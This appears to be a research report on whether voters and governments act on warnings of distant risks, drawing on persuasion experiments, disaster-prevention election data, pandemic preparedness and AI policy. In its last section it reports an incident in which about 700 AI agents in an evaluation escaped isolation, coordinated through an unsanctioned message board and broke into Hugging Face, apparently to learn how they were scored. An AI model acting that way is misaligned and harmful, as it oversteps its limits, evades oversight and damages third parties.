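Changing only the name of the technology seems to matter less than changing the description or the alternatives. In an earlier US survey by GovAI, an AI governance research center, about the same share of people agreed that the technology needs careful management whether the question called it "AI", "robots" or both.

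### How long the effects last

Researchers in these studies measured reactions immediately or on the same evening, so the results cannot show whether the messages had a lasting effect. Experiments on other political topics suggest that much of the effect fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that British adults who had discussed an issue with a chatbot, typically for about nine minutes, kept 36% to 42% of the change in their views a month later. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers contacted participants again in September 2026 and found that all the effects had shrunk substantially and that those of human persuaders were no longer detectable.

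If readers of the February headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's study kept 40% of the effect, the rise of 0.28 on the five-point scale would fall to about 0.11 within a month. Five headlines probably have a smaller lasting effect than a conversation. But people see news coverage repeatedly, and a study that exposes them once cannot test whether repetition would build lasting concern.

A lasting change in belief might not change priorities much either. If newly persuaded people ranked issues like the voters in The Argument's poll who already expected extinction, convincing the entire electorate would raise the share who list AI among their top two issues only from 6% to about 7%. They might rank issues differently, though, if an alarming event had convinced them.

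### Why warnings of extinction have weak effects

Disbelief is the best-supported explanation. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments thought existential harm less likely than present harms, and Roniger found that people thought the frightening article less credible, which reduced its effect. Technical arguments may not help much. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read material on AI safety and said what they found implausible. One complained that it extrapolated from trends in computing power in the style of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The experts' concern rose only slightly, and the result was inconclusive. But disbelief doesn't explain why some voters who already expect extinction still put other issues first.

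For those voters, a feeling of helplessness is a more plausible explanation. Roniger's results suggest that people back regulation when they think it will work, as do Jacobs and Matthews's trust experiments. In the August focus groups, some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. A direct test would give everyone the same warning and randomly vary the evidence they see that a particular safety rule works.

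Distrust of the messenger depends on who is speaking and to whom. Conservatives dismissed the executives' warnings, while liberals largely accepted them. Blue Rose found that 67% of respondents also distrusted assurances from government and technology industry leaders that AI will not cause widespread job losses, while 26% trusted them. People who discount an executive's warning therefore do not necessarily think AI is safe.

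High initial concern probably doesn't explain why messages have weak effects on the general public's beliefs, since only 2% of Roniger's control group gave the risk the highest rating. Agreement had little room to rise at Harvard, where 93% of the audience agreed before the talk that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Nationally, support for regulation may already be so high that a frightening message has few people left to win over. Engagious found that participants supported all six of the policies it tested whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. In a 2023 survey described in Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 26% of Americans disagreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. The most common reason, which 36% of them mentioned, was that other problems, especially climate change,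 mattered more.

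## Election records: whether voters reward prevention

Election records show how people voted after governments spent money on disasters, rather than what people say they would do in surveys and experiments. They can therefore show whether politicians gain votes from prevention. AI safety is too new to have an election record, so the evidence comes from floods, storms and other natural disasters.

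### Votes in 3,141 American counties

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. They used data on the country's 3,141 counties and similar units, except those in Alaska, which does not report votes by county. Relief spending was mostly direct payments, for example to farmers who had lost their crops. Prevention spending included flood control, planning for hurricanes and earthquakes, and training for firefighters.

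Counties that get a lot of relief differ from other counties in many ways, including how often storms hit them and how they usually vote. Healy and Malhotra adjusted for this with county and year fixed effects. County fixed effects account for anything that stays the same in a county from one election to the next, such as its climate, and year fixed effects account for anything that affects the whole country in one election, such as a recession. If the president's party gains 2 points nationwide but 3 points in a county whose relief has gone up, the method attributes only the extra point to relief. Fixed effects cannot remove the influence of local changes, such as a factory closing, but the results barely changed when Healy and Malhotra also controlled for local income growth.

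The president's party won more votes where relief spending had risen. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person added about 0.77 percentage points to the party's share of a county's vote, or about one extra vote for every $27,000. Prevention spending had no detectable effect, and the data were precise enough to rule out an effect close to that of relief. Even at the top of the 95% confidence interval, a given rise in prevention spending would win less than a sixth of the votes that the same rise in relief would.

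The estimated effect of relief on votes may be somewhat too large, because presidents do not distribute relief at random. A county that had given the president's party one more percentage point of the vote in the previous election received about 1.8% more relief. Healy and Malhotra controlled for the previous vote, but presidents may also favor places where their support is already growing for other reasons. Such favoritism does not explain why prevention won no votes.

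Federal spending matched these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion in damage a year. The government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on prevention.

### How much prevention saved

Healy and Malhotra also estimated the benefits of prevention, since voters would have good reason to ignore it if it did not work. When a county's prevention spending over two election cycles rose by 1%, disaster damage in the next cycle fell by about 0.105%. Damage across the country averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so that reduction equals $49.4 million. Prevention spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so a 1% increase equals $6.7 million. Each additional dollar therefore avoided $7.37 of damage within a single cycle.

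A levee keeps preventing damage after that, but it wears out, and later savings are worth less today. With 4% interest and 6% wear a year, each cycle's savings are worth about 68% of the previous cycle's, so the total value of a dollar is 7.37 × (0.68 + 0.46 + 0.31 + …), or about $15.

Given the statistical uncertainty in the 0.105% estimate, the saving within one cycle could plausibly be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13, though even the low end is more than the cost. The estimate is also an average for projects that the government chose to fund. Those were probably among the most urgent, so an additional dollar would save less.

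### Five possible reasons

Healy and Malhotra considered five reasons why voters might reward relief but not prevention, and tested four of them.

| Possible reason | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relief gives money to individuals, while prevention protects everyone in an area | Separate payments to individuals from collective spending | Voters rewarded only relief paid to individuals |
| Relief is visible and makes the news, while prevention does not | Look for a reward for the largest prevention projects | No reward, but no data on news coverage |
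| The benefits of prevention may come after the president who paid for it has left office | Look only at projects that began and ended within one presidential term | No reward |
| Nobody can see how bad a disaster would have been without prevention | None | – |
| Voters are shortsighted and prefer immediate benefits | Compare spending in the year before the election with spending over three years | Similar effects |

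The first reason has the best support. Payments to individuals had a clear effect on votes, while relief that helped a whole community, such as money for clearing debris, had none. This also counts against the idea that voters don't notice prevention, because residents would almost certainly notice crews clearing their streets after a storm. Only 0.4% of prevention spending went to individuals, too little to test whether voters would reward that kind of prevention.

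The test of shortsightedness is weak. It shows that voters respond no more to recent spending than to spending two years earlier. But a voter who cares only about immediate benefits would ignore a levee in either case, because most of its benefits lie in the future. Healy and Malhotra themselves call voters myopic in the sense that they won't spend on disasters before they happen.

Hartmann's experiment in Malawi suggested that people value preparedness when they know it has worked. This supports the explanation that people fail to see what prevention achieved, which Healy and Malhotra did not test.

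### Whether people want prevention

A voter who wants more prevention may still not reward it on election day. Healy and Malhotra inferred what voters want from how they voted, while Gilens and colleagues asked people directly in national surveys of 2,932 adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. A survey company recruited the samples to resemble the population, but not at random. In 2021, 69% wanted the government to prioritize prevention over relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. The results were similar in 2023, when Covid-19 was less on people's minds, although support for more prevention spending had fallen somewhat.

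Respondents also still preferred prevention after reading counterarguments. They read nine reasons for prioritizing prevention and ten for prioritizing relief, with a random half reading the reasons for prevention first. One reason for relief was that prevention money is easier to misspend because its results are harder to see. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with prioritizing prevention averaged 0.80 among people who had read only the case for prevention and 0.72 among those who had read both cases. Agreement with prioritizing relief averaged 0.61 among people who had read only the case for relief and 0.55 among those who had read both. Many people must have agreed with both statements, which suggests that some were just being agreeable. That should raise both scores, though, so it doesn't explain why prevention scored higher.

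Before the survey mentioned either prevention or relief, respondents wrote down what came to mind about disaster spending. About 30% mentioned prevention and 33% mentioned relief, so the idea of prevention did not come from the survey.

Respondents then imagined a governor running for re-election and rated their likelihood of voting for that person from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely). A governor who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention averaged 0.57, compared with 0.44 for one who had not increased prevention spending. For relief, the averages were 0.48 and 0.45. In the main estimate, increasing prevention spending raised support for a governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending.

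This result conflicts less with the county data than it seems to, because the question did not say that respondents or their neighbors would receive any of the relief money. The relief it described therefore resembles the collective relief that real voters also did not reward. A governor who had sent respondents a check might have done much better.

### Votes on prevention itself

People might not vote the way they answer surveys, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes on prevention. They found 12 statewide ballot measures on natural disasters between 1990 and 2022. State legislatures put 11 of these to voters in general elections, and 9 passed (82%). In general elections from 1990 to 2016, voters passed 75% of the 1,895 measures on all subjects that legislatures put to them.

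With so few measures, this shows only that prevention is not unusually unpopular. One more defeat would have lowered the pass rate to 73%. Some measures were not clearly about prevention. One in Louisiana let the state use its reserve fund for costs from federally declared disasters, and those costs could include relief. Legislatures may also have waited for a recent disaster before asking voters for money.

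The largest bond measure, California's Proposition 1E of 2006, is an example of this timing. Experts had called flood protection in the state's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. The proposition raised about $4 billion for levees and other flood defenses and won 64% of the vote. Healy and Malhotra point out that it won 67% in Los Angeles County, where voters were willing to pay for flood protection even though most of the money was for projects elsewhere.

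Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), from the university where Short now works, goes further and claims the ballot measures confirm that Americans vote for candidates who prioritize prevention. But the measures show support for policies, not candidates, and the governors in the survey were imaginary. The difference matters because voters can see exactly what they are paying for in a ballot measure, while a presidential candidate's record on flood control is one fact among hundreds, and most voters have probably never heard of it.

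### How much prevention, and what changes people's minds

In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave $48 million to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino interpret this as a public preference for relief, while Gilens and colleagues count it as support for prevention. The second reading seems a better guide to policy, because the median respondent gave preparedness a much larger share than it gets in practice. Bechtel and Mannino also report that the federal government spent about 30 times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, which is only about $3 million of every $100 million for preparedness.

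The figure of 48 may be partly an artifact, because people who have no firm view often split money about evenly, as participants did when Elga and colleagues asked them to divide a budget among extinction risks. The figure shows that few people object to spending much more on prevention, but not that they have a particular amount in mind.

In Bechtel and Mannino's survey, neither respondents' own reports of living through a disaster nor county records of injuries and economic damage predicted how much people would spend on preparation. People who described themselves as more patient gave it about $2 million more out of $100 million.

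Information had a larger effect. Some respondents read that more preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They gave preparation about $5 million more than the $44 million average among people who had not read this. Republicans and Democrats responded similarly, as did people with and without experience of disasters. The information was one-sided and the change was modest, so ignorance of how well prevention works explains at most part of why people don't demand more of it.

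The respondents were not very sensitive to cost either. In another question, a dam would reduce the damage from a flood by $20 million, and the researchers randomly varied its price. On a scale up to 100, support averaged 63 when the dam cost $14 million and 68 when it cost $2 million. People seem to react more to the idea of a protective measure than to its exact return.

### Why support does not become votes

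A common way to reconcile the surveys with the county data is to suppose that voters want prevention but do not see governments provide it. The news media cover disasters and relief efforts but rarely cover levees that hold. Gilens and colleagues favor this explanation because respondents rewarded prevention when the survey told them about it.

Suppose, as in the survey, that voters who notice prevention reward it 3.3 times as much as voters who notice relief reward relief. In the county data, the reward for prevention is less than a sixth of the reward for relief. For invisibility alone to explain this, no more than about one voter could notice prevention for every 20 who notice relief. This is believable for firefighter training, but less so for a large flood-control project. Invisibility therefore probably explains some of the gap, and relief going directly to individuals explains some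 of the rest.

One federal program offers a hint that publicity could lead voters to reward prevention. In the late 1990s, Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for disaster prevention and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, under a Democratic president, the change in the Democratic vote was 1.9 percentage points more favorable to the party in these places than in other counties. The government did not choose the communities at random, so Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive.

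Politicians may also underestimate voters' interest in prevention. Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor surveyed the public and state legislators for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*. The public was as interested in preparedness as in relief, but legislators reported being less responsive to voters' views on preparedness. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief on their research, legislators typically think the public cares more about relief. Politicians who believe this have little reason to publicize the prevention they fund. Voters can't reward prevention they don't hear about, which seems to confirm the politicians' belief.

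But the legislators may be right about what wins elections. Anderson and colleagues measured what people want, while Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that a president who wants votes should still send checks after a disaster. A legislator could know that constituents like levees and still be right to expect no votes for building one.

Publicity might change politicians' incentives directly. Gilens and colleagues describe an experiment in which some local officials learned that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. Those officials became more willing to back repairs that required a large tax increase. Short thinks voters are unlikely to punish prevention spending if it is not wasteful, both parties support it, and officials explain why it is needed.

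### Evidence from other countries

Most of the later evidence from outside the United States concerns relief, and it largely agrees with the American result. After the Elbe river flooded parts of Germany in 2002, the government's response raised the incumbent party's vote by 7 percentage points in the affected areas. Bechtel and Hainmueller found that a quarter of this gain remained in the 2005 election and none in 2009. In *Voting after a major flood*, Neugart and Rode (2020) studied the relief program after Germany's 2013 flood. The incumbent party gained 0.9 to 2.5 points more in flooded places in the former East Germany than in those in the West. They attribute the difference to eastern voters' shorter experience of democracy.

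Mexico provides a cleaner test because its government paid drought relief automatically when rainfall fell below a fixed threshold. Places just above and just below the threshold should be similar except for the payment. *Voters Response to Natural Disasters Aid* reports that payments raised the vote for the president's party by about 7.6 points. Recipients seem to have rewarded the party, while people who received nothing punished it. This supports the idea that voters respond to money they receive themselves.

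Disaster relief does not always win votes. *Do Natural Disasters Affect Voting Behavior* found that Croatian voters in areas flooded in 2014 and 2015 seemed to turn against the government, but this effect disappeared after controlling for other differences between the areas. Relief spending had no effect either. Hurricane Katrina was an exception to the American pattern of voters rewarding relief. The federal government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast, yet the president's party lost heavily in 2006 and 2008, perhaps because news coverage of the botched early response had already shaped opinion.

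Disasters also do little to persuade people to vote for parties that promise to prevent the next one. According to *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*, surveys of more than 600,000 people showed that direct exposure to Germany's severe 2021 floods had a negligible effect on concern about climate change or willingness to vote for the Green Party. In Italy, Storm Vaia benefited the Lega, a party skeptical of climate policy. Political scientists Simone Cremaschi and Piero Stanig conclude that voters cared more about the rescue effort than about the environment, according to Bocconi's *Vaia and the Ballot Box*.

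Swiss voters reacted differently, probably because they could vote on climate policies directly in referendums. *Do natural disasters help the environment* (Baccini and Leemann 2020) found that a flood could raise the vote for such policies by 20 percent. As with California's levees, people supported prevention when it was on the ballot.

None of these studies compared votes with government spending on prevention, so the finding that voters ignore such spending still rests mainly on American presidential elections. Voters in some other countries may respond differently.

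### What carries over to AI

AI safety measures share most of the features that kept disaster prevention from winning votes. They protect everyone without paying individual voters, and testing a model before its release is less visible than building a dam. If no catastrophe follows, voters can't tell whether the tests prevented one or there was never any danger. A president who funded AI safety because it polled well could therefore gain few votes from it, as with flood control.

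The lack of a past AI disaster makes it harder to win voters' support for prevention. Anderson and colleagues found that information about previous losses raised support for preparedness, and Bechtel and Mannino could tell respondents what Katrina had cost and what preparation would have saved. Healy and Malhotra could estimate the return on each dollar spent on preparedness because thousands of counties had suffered damage over many years. Advocates of AI safety have no such figures and can offer only models like Jones's, whose results depend heavily on the assumed risk.

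An early AI disaster would give voters something to judge prevention against, but perhaps not for long. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and other flood defenses among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called hurricane protection the top concern. The first question allowed two answers, but that can't explain most of the drop. Bechtel and Mannino's results also suggest that people who lived through an AI disaster would not necessarily want more prevention than anyone else.

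Voters might also reward the wrong kind of prevention. Healy and Malhotra suggest that the US government may have focused too much on airline security after the September 11 attacks because passengers could see it. Politicians could similarly gain more from measures that people notice, such as limits on children's chatbot use, than from security checks inside AI laboratories.

Legislators may not make quite the same mistake about AI that they make about disasters. Congressional staff seem to have been right that few voters would treat AI as a top issue in 2026, but they may underestimate support for particular rules, such as safety standards.

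Defense spending shows that voters can support protection against a threat they rarely see. Gilens and colleagues point out that such spending is also hard to monitor, open to corruption and of no visible use in peacetime. In a 2006 survey, 78% of Americans called national defense a very important priority, and 70% said the same of disaster preparedness. But memories of past wars help sustain support for defense, and defense spending brings jobs and contracts to particular places, which AI safety mostly does not.

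The evidence on ballot measures suggests that support for AI safety would be clearest in a vote on a specific rule with a stated cost. A state referendum on mandatory safety testing would test what voters want more fairly than a race between candidates who differ on many issues. If such measures passed but the candidates who backed them gained nothing, the pattern would match the one for floods.

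## Institutional records: when governments and companies act on warnings

Voters influence what governments do about distant risks, but officials also act on expert advice, exercises and budget rules that most voters never see. Pandemics are a well-documented example because governments received detailed warnings for years before one struck, and have since had time to act on what they learned.

### Pandemic warnings before 2020

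In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board warned of a respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. The World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) had set up the board, a panel of political leaders and health experts, a year earlier. In *A World at Risk* (2019), its members complained of a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments increase their efforts during a serious threat and forget about them once it subsides. Governments had not carried out many of the recommendations experts made after the 2009 flu pandemic and the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak. Fifty-nine countries had written national plans for health emergencies, but none had fully funded one.

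The board cited estimates that most countries could reach an acceptable level of preparedness for $1 to $2 per person a year, or roughly $8 billion to $15 billion worldwide. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID-19* (Sharfstein and Lurie, 2023) cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the US economy more than $16 trillion. Counting only that loss, spending $15 billion a year would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by about 0.1 percentage points.

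In August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) also ran a four-day exercise called Crimson Contagion, in which 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals practiced responding to a new flu virus that was spreading quickly around the world. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), the department would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies, and did not have it. The federal disaster fund was probably not available either, because the law did not define a flu pandemic as a major disaster. The country lacked the factories or raw materials to make enough vaccines, masks and syringes.

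The official in charge of the exercise signed a summary of these findings on December 9, 2019. Three weeks later, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) learned of the outbreak that became Covid-19, according to a majority report of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022). Three weeks was too short to fix the problems, but a 2018 exercise, Clade X, had also found the country unprepared. A speaker quoted by the National Academies said officials never took the preparedness plans seriously.

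Officials had some reason to think they were ready. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which preparedness researchers had spent two and a half years developing, ranked the United States first in the world, with 83.5 points out of 100. President Trump cited the ranking at a press conference in February 2020. More than a million Americans died of Covid-19 in a little over two years. Sharfstein and Lurie think preparedness programs had relied on false assumptions about ordinary public health services, such as laboratories and data systems. This makes the benefits of preparedness spending harder to estimate, because a country could buy equipment and write plans without reducing its risk much.

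### Whether the money follows the disasters

American spending has largely followed the cycle that the board described. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress passed the Bioterrorism Act of 2002 almost unanimously and spent billions of dollars on medical stockpiles, hospitals and local health departments. But hospital preparedness funding then fell from $515 million in 2003 to $275.5 million in 2020, a 47% cut before inflation, according to *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19*. In 2020, Congress gave hospitals and other health care providers more than $130 billion in one-time Covid relief, about 470 times the annual preparedness budget. Some of the relief replaced income that hospitals had lost, so the ratio overstates how much more Congress spent on responding to the pandemic than on preparing for one.

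Emergency money can also arrive late. The Obama administration asked for funding to fight the Zika virus in February 2016, and Congress approved $1.1 billion seven months later. Meanwhile, officials used almost $700 million in existing funds, mostly left over from the Ebola response, according to KFF's *The Status of Funding for Zika*. Sharfstein and Lurie report that the government withdrew funding for a Zika vaccine once the epidemic subsided. The 2009 H1N1 flu was less dangerous than feared, and the weaknesses it exposed led to no major policy response.

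Foreign aid also went overwhelmingly to relief. Researchers at IHME, a health research institute at the University of Washington, found that donors gave $37.8 billion for the health response to Covid-19 in poorer countries in 2020 and 2021, and $1.8 billion for pandemic preparedness. The first sum was 252% of the target an international panel had recommended, and the second was 12% of its target. Some tilt toward response is sensible during an emergency, but it does not explain why donors exceeded the response target and fell so far short on preparedness.

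The table compares three measures of attention at a high point and afterwards.

| Measure | High point | Later |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital preparedness budget | $515 million (2003) | $275.5 million (2020) |
| Worldwide aid for health | About $80 billion (2021) | $39.1 billion (2025) |
| Staff of the White House pandemic office | 15 (2024) | None (mid-2025), one (July 2026) |

The figures for health aid need care because the total includes programs for other diseases, such as HIV and malaria. CSIS's *The CommonHealth Live! on Financing Global Health in 2025* puts aid at about $50 billion a year before the pandemic and at about that level again afterwards. Covid spending would have fallen as the disease receded even if donors had learned the pandemic's lessons. The further drop to $39.1 billion in 2025 reflects broad cuts to aid, so it is weak evidence that donors have lost interest in pandemics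 in particular. IHME expects the total to fall again, to $36.2 billion by 2030, according to Devpolicy Blog's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025).

Health departments hire and train people during an emergency, then lose them when the temporary funding runs out. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2025), from Trust for America's Health, argues for steady funding for this reason. The organization lobbies for public health budgets, but Sharfstein and Lurie make the same point about staff and computer systems.

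Some investments in preparedness did last. After bird flu made headlines in 2005, the US government spent hundreds of millions of dollars on flu vaccines, and in 2006 Congress created an agency to develop vaccines and drugs for both natural and deliberate outbreaks. Sharfstein and Lurie credit this spending with speeding up the mRNA vaccines used against Covid-19. Officials funded the work because they feared a flu pandemic that had not yet happened, although an outbreak in birds and the 2003 SARS epidemic had made one easier to imagine.

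### What remains of the response to Covid-19

After Covid-19, Congress passed a law creating a White House pandemic office, but the law did not guarantee that the office would be staffed. It stood empty from mid-2025 until July 2026, when the administration appointed one official to lead it, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. By then the government was dealing with a record measles outbreak and a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The White House said that three of its policy councils were handling pandemic preparedness together, so the work may have continued while the office was empty. But the timing of the appointment fits the idea that governments staff such offices more reliably in response to outbreaks than in response to forecasts.

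In May 2025, HHS also revoked a contract worth nearly $600 million for Moderna to develop a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. In August, it began winding down 22 other mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that mRNA vaccines do not protect effectively against infections like Covid and flu, and that the money would go to safer types of vaccine. Sharfstein and Lurie, by contrast, describe the Covid vaccines as safe and effective. These cancellations came from a dispute over which vaccines work, so fading attention alone does not explain them.

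Worldwide investment in developing pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments was still declining in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Pasteur Network's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow*. The change of government in Washington in January 2025 cannot have caused that decline.

Congress has been steadier than the White House in funding hospital preparedness. The president's budget request for fiscal 2026 proposed ending the $240 million hospital preparedness program, which it called "wasteful and unfocused", according to E&E News' *Hospitals use this program to evacuate in disasters*. It would also have cut the CDC's program for state and local preparedness by 52%, according to ASPPH, an association of public health schools. But Congress kept the budget line that includes hospital preparedness, at $305 million in 2025 and $307 million in 2026, according to Trust for America's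 Health's *Hospital Preparedness Program / Health Care Readiness and Recovery* (2026). This supports Downs's observation that programs tend to survive after public interest fades.

A program can survive without achieving much. Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that HHS does not collect information on whether states can do what its guidance describes, such as testing for a new pathogen on a large scale. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) also reports that the two agencies running the state and hospital programs managed them jointly until 2018 but no longer have a formal way to coordinate them.

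International cooperation on pandemics has moved slowly. WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement by consensus on May 20, 2025, after more than three years of negotiation, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). The same assembly approved a 20% increase in membership fees. But countries cannot sign the agreement until they settle an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and treatments that come from them. In May 2026, they extended the talks, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new goal for finishing the annex, more than seven years after Covid-19 appeared.

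The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, whose mandate ends in 2026, has concluded that the world is not safer from pandemics. According to its *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), mpox vaccines took almost two years to reach affected poor countries, compared with 17 months for Covid-19 vaccines. The board advocates for more spending, and its conclusion rests partly on rising risks as well as falling effort. It has asked governments to replace it with a permanent monitor.

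### How official rules discount the future

The US government has a standing rule for valuing harms that lie decades away. The president's Office of Management and Budget sets it in Circular A-4, which agencies use to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations. Under the 2003 version, agencies generally calculated results at discount rates of both 3% and 7% a year. The 3% rate was for effects on people's consumption, and the 7% rate was for money that would otherwise go into private investment.

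In November 2023 the budget office replaced both with a single rate of 2%. It started from 1.7%, the average inflation-adjusted return on safe long-term government debt over 30 years, then added 0.3 percentage points to switch to a different inflation index, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Circular A-4 Appendix* (2023). The rate is therefore an estimate of the return people demand for waiting when they lend money safely, not a judgment about the value of future people.

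The new rate applied to proposed rules from March 2024, but the budget office rescinded the guidance in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. The reversal followed a deregulation order by President Trump, as the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains.

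For a loss of $1 trillion, the present value depends on the rate and on how far away the loss is.

| Years until the loss | At 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $942 billion | $915 billion | $816 billion |
| 10 | $820 billion | $744 billion | $508 billion |
| 50 | $372 billion | $228 billion | $34 billion |

At 50 years, the loss counts for about 11 times as much at 2% as at 7%. The 11-to-1 ratio from the survey by Cropper and colleagues would reduce a $1 trillion loss at that distance to about $91 billion. The comparison is rough, since the survey concerned lives and the table concerns money. But it suggests that ordinary people give the distant future more weight than an agency using 7% does, and less than one using 2% or 3%.

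The choice of discount rate matters much less if the danger from AI is close. Circular A-4 governs analyses of regulations, so it does not bind Congress when it passes laws or budgets. The return to the 2003 rates could weaken the official case for a rule against a danger in 2076, but it barely explains why governments have done so little about AI so far.

### AI policy before and after the first major incident

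Governments took several steps on AI before any serious incident. The table lists prominent ones since 2023, along with company actions and policy reversals. The list is selective, so the number of entries of each kind means little.

| Date | Step | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI company heads and scientists sign a statement on the risk of extinction | Forecasts |
| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers to report safety tests of the most capable models | Forecasts |
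| November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union sign a declaration at Bletchley Park in England | Forecasts |
| May 2024 | The US and Chinese governments hold talks on AI | Forecasts |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes an AI safety bill, SB 1047 | Forecasts led to the bill |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order | Concern about competitiveness |
| August 2025 | EU rules for general-purpose AI models begin to apply | Mostly forecasts |
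| September 2025 | California enacts a narrower safety law, SB 53 | Forecasts |
| November 2025 | The European Commission proposes delaying other parts of the EU AI Act | Late technical standards and compliance costs |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause of some training | Probably the July break-in |
| September 2026 | Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduce a bill to ban superintelligence | Forecasts, after the break-in |
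| September 2026 | The US announces an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents | Probably both |
| September 20 to October 1, 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model's access to the internet |
| November 2026 | California sues OpenAI | The July break-in |

The early steps on AI show that governments sometimes act before harm occurs. When the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, published the extinction statement, nobody could point to a disaster. Six months later, the governments at Bletchley, including those of the United States and China, agreed that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, however, and officials could see for themselves that it conversed fluently. They may have responded to this sudden advance as much as to expert predictions.

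These steps required little, and some were easy to undo. The Bletchley declaration was not binding, and Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut down models that cost more than $100 million to train, and by letting the state sue if such a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it targeted the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, is a much weaker law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It is still binding, and legislators passed it without waiting for a disaster.

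The European Union's record is similarly mixed. Its rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which include a requirement to assess systemic risks, took effect on schedule in August 2025. The Commission proposed delaying the rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028 at the latest. The proposed delay is therefore better evidence of trouble with ordinary regulation than of neglect of catastrophic risk.

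The events of 2026 led to more disruptive action. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and, on August 18, announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behavior. A second pause, lasting 11 days, followed in September after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI then ended live internet access for the training of its most advanced models.

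A company had already set limits for itself in published safety thresholds, but these two stoppages followed events. California's lawsuit of November 16 also depends on the incident. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, so earlier warnings may matter in court even if they did not change the company's conduct. Wiener worried that liability cannot punish a company after a catastrophe. A lawsuit over a smaller event avoids that problem, although it still comes after some harm.

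The Sanders and Casar bill is harder to classify because it targets a future system, but its sponsors introduced it two months after the break-in. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It had not become law by early December. The September announcement with China also followed earlier talks, which began when the two governments met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the new channel for incidents suggests that recent events influenced its form. In November the two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen, and President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details.

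Jones and Baumgartner's theory predicts a burst of rules after such an incident. No clear burst had come within five months, but that is too little time to count strongly against the theory. Congress took about nine months to pass the Bioterrorism Act after the 2001 attacks, and seven to approve money for Zika. AI also advanced rapidly during 2026, so some of the action after July might have happened without the break-in.

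### Attention and spending

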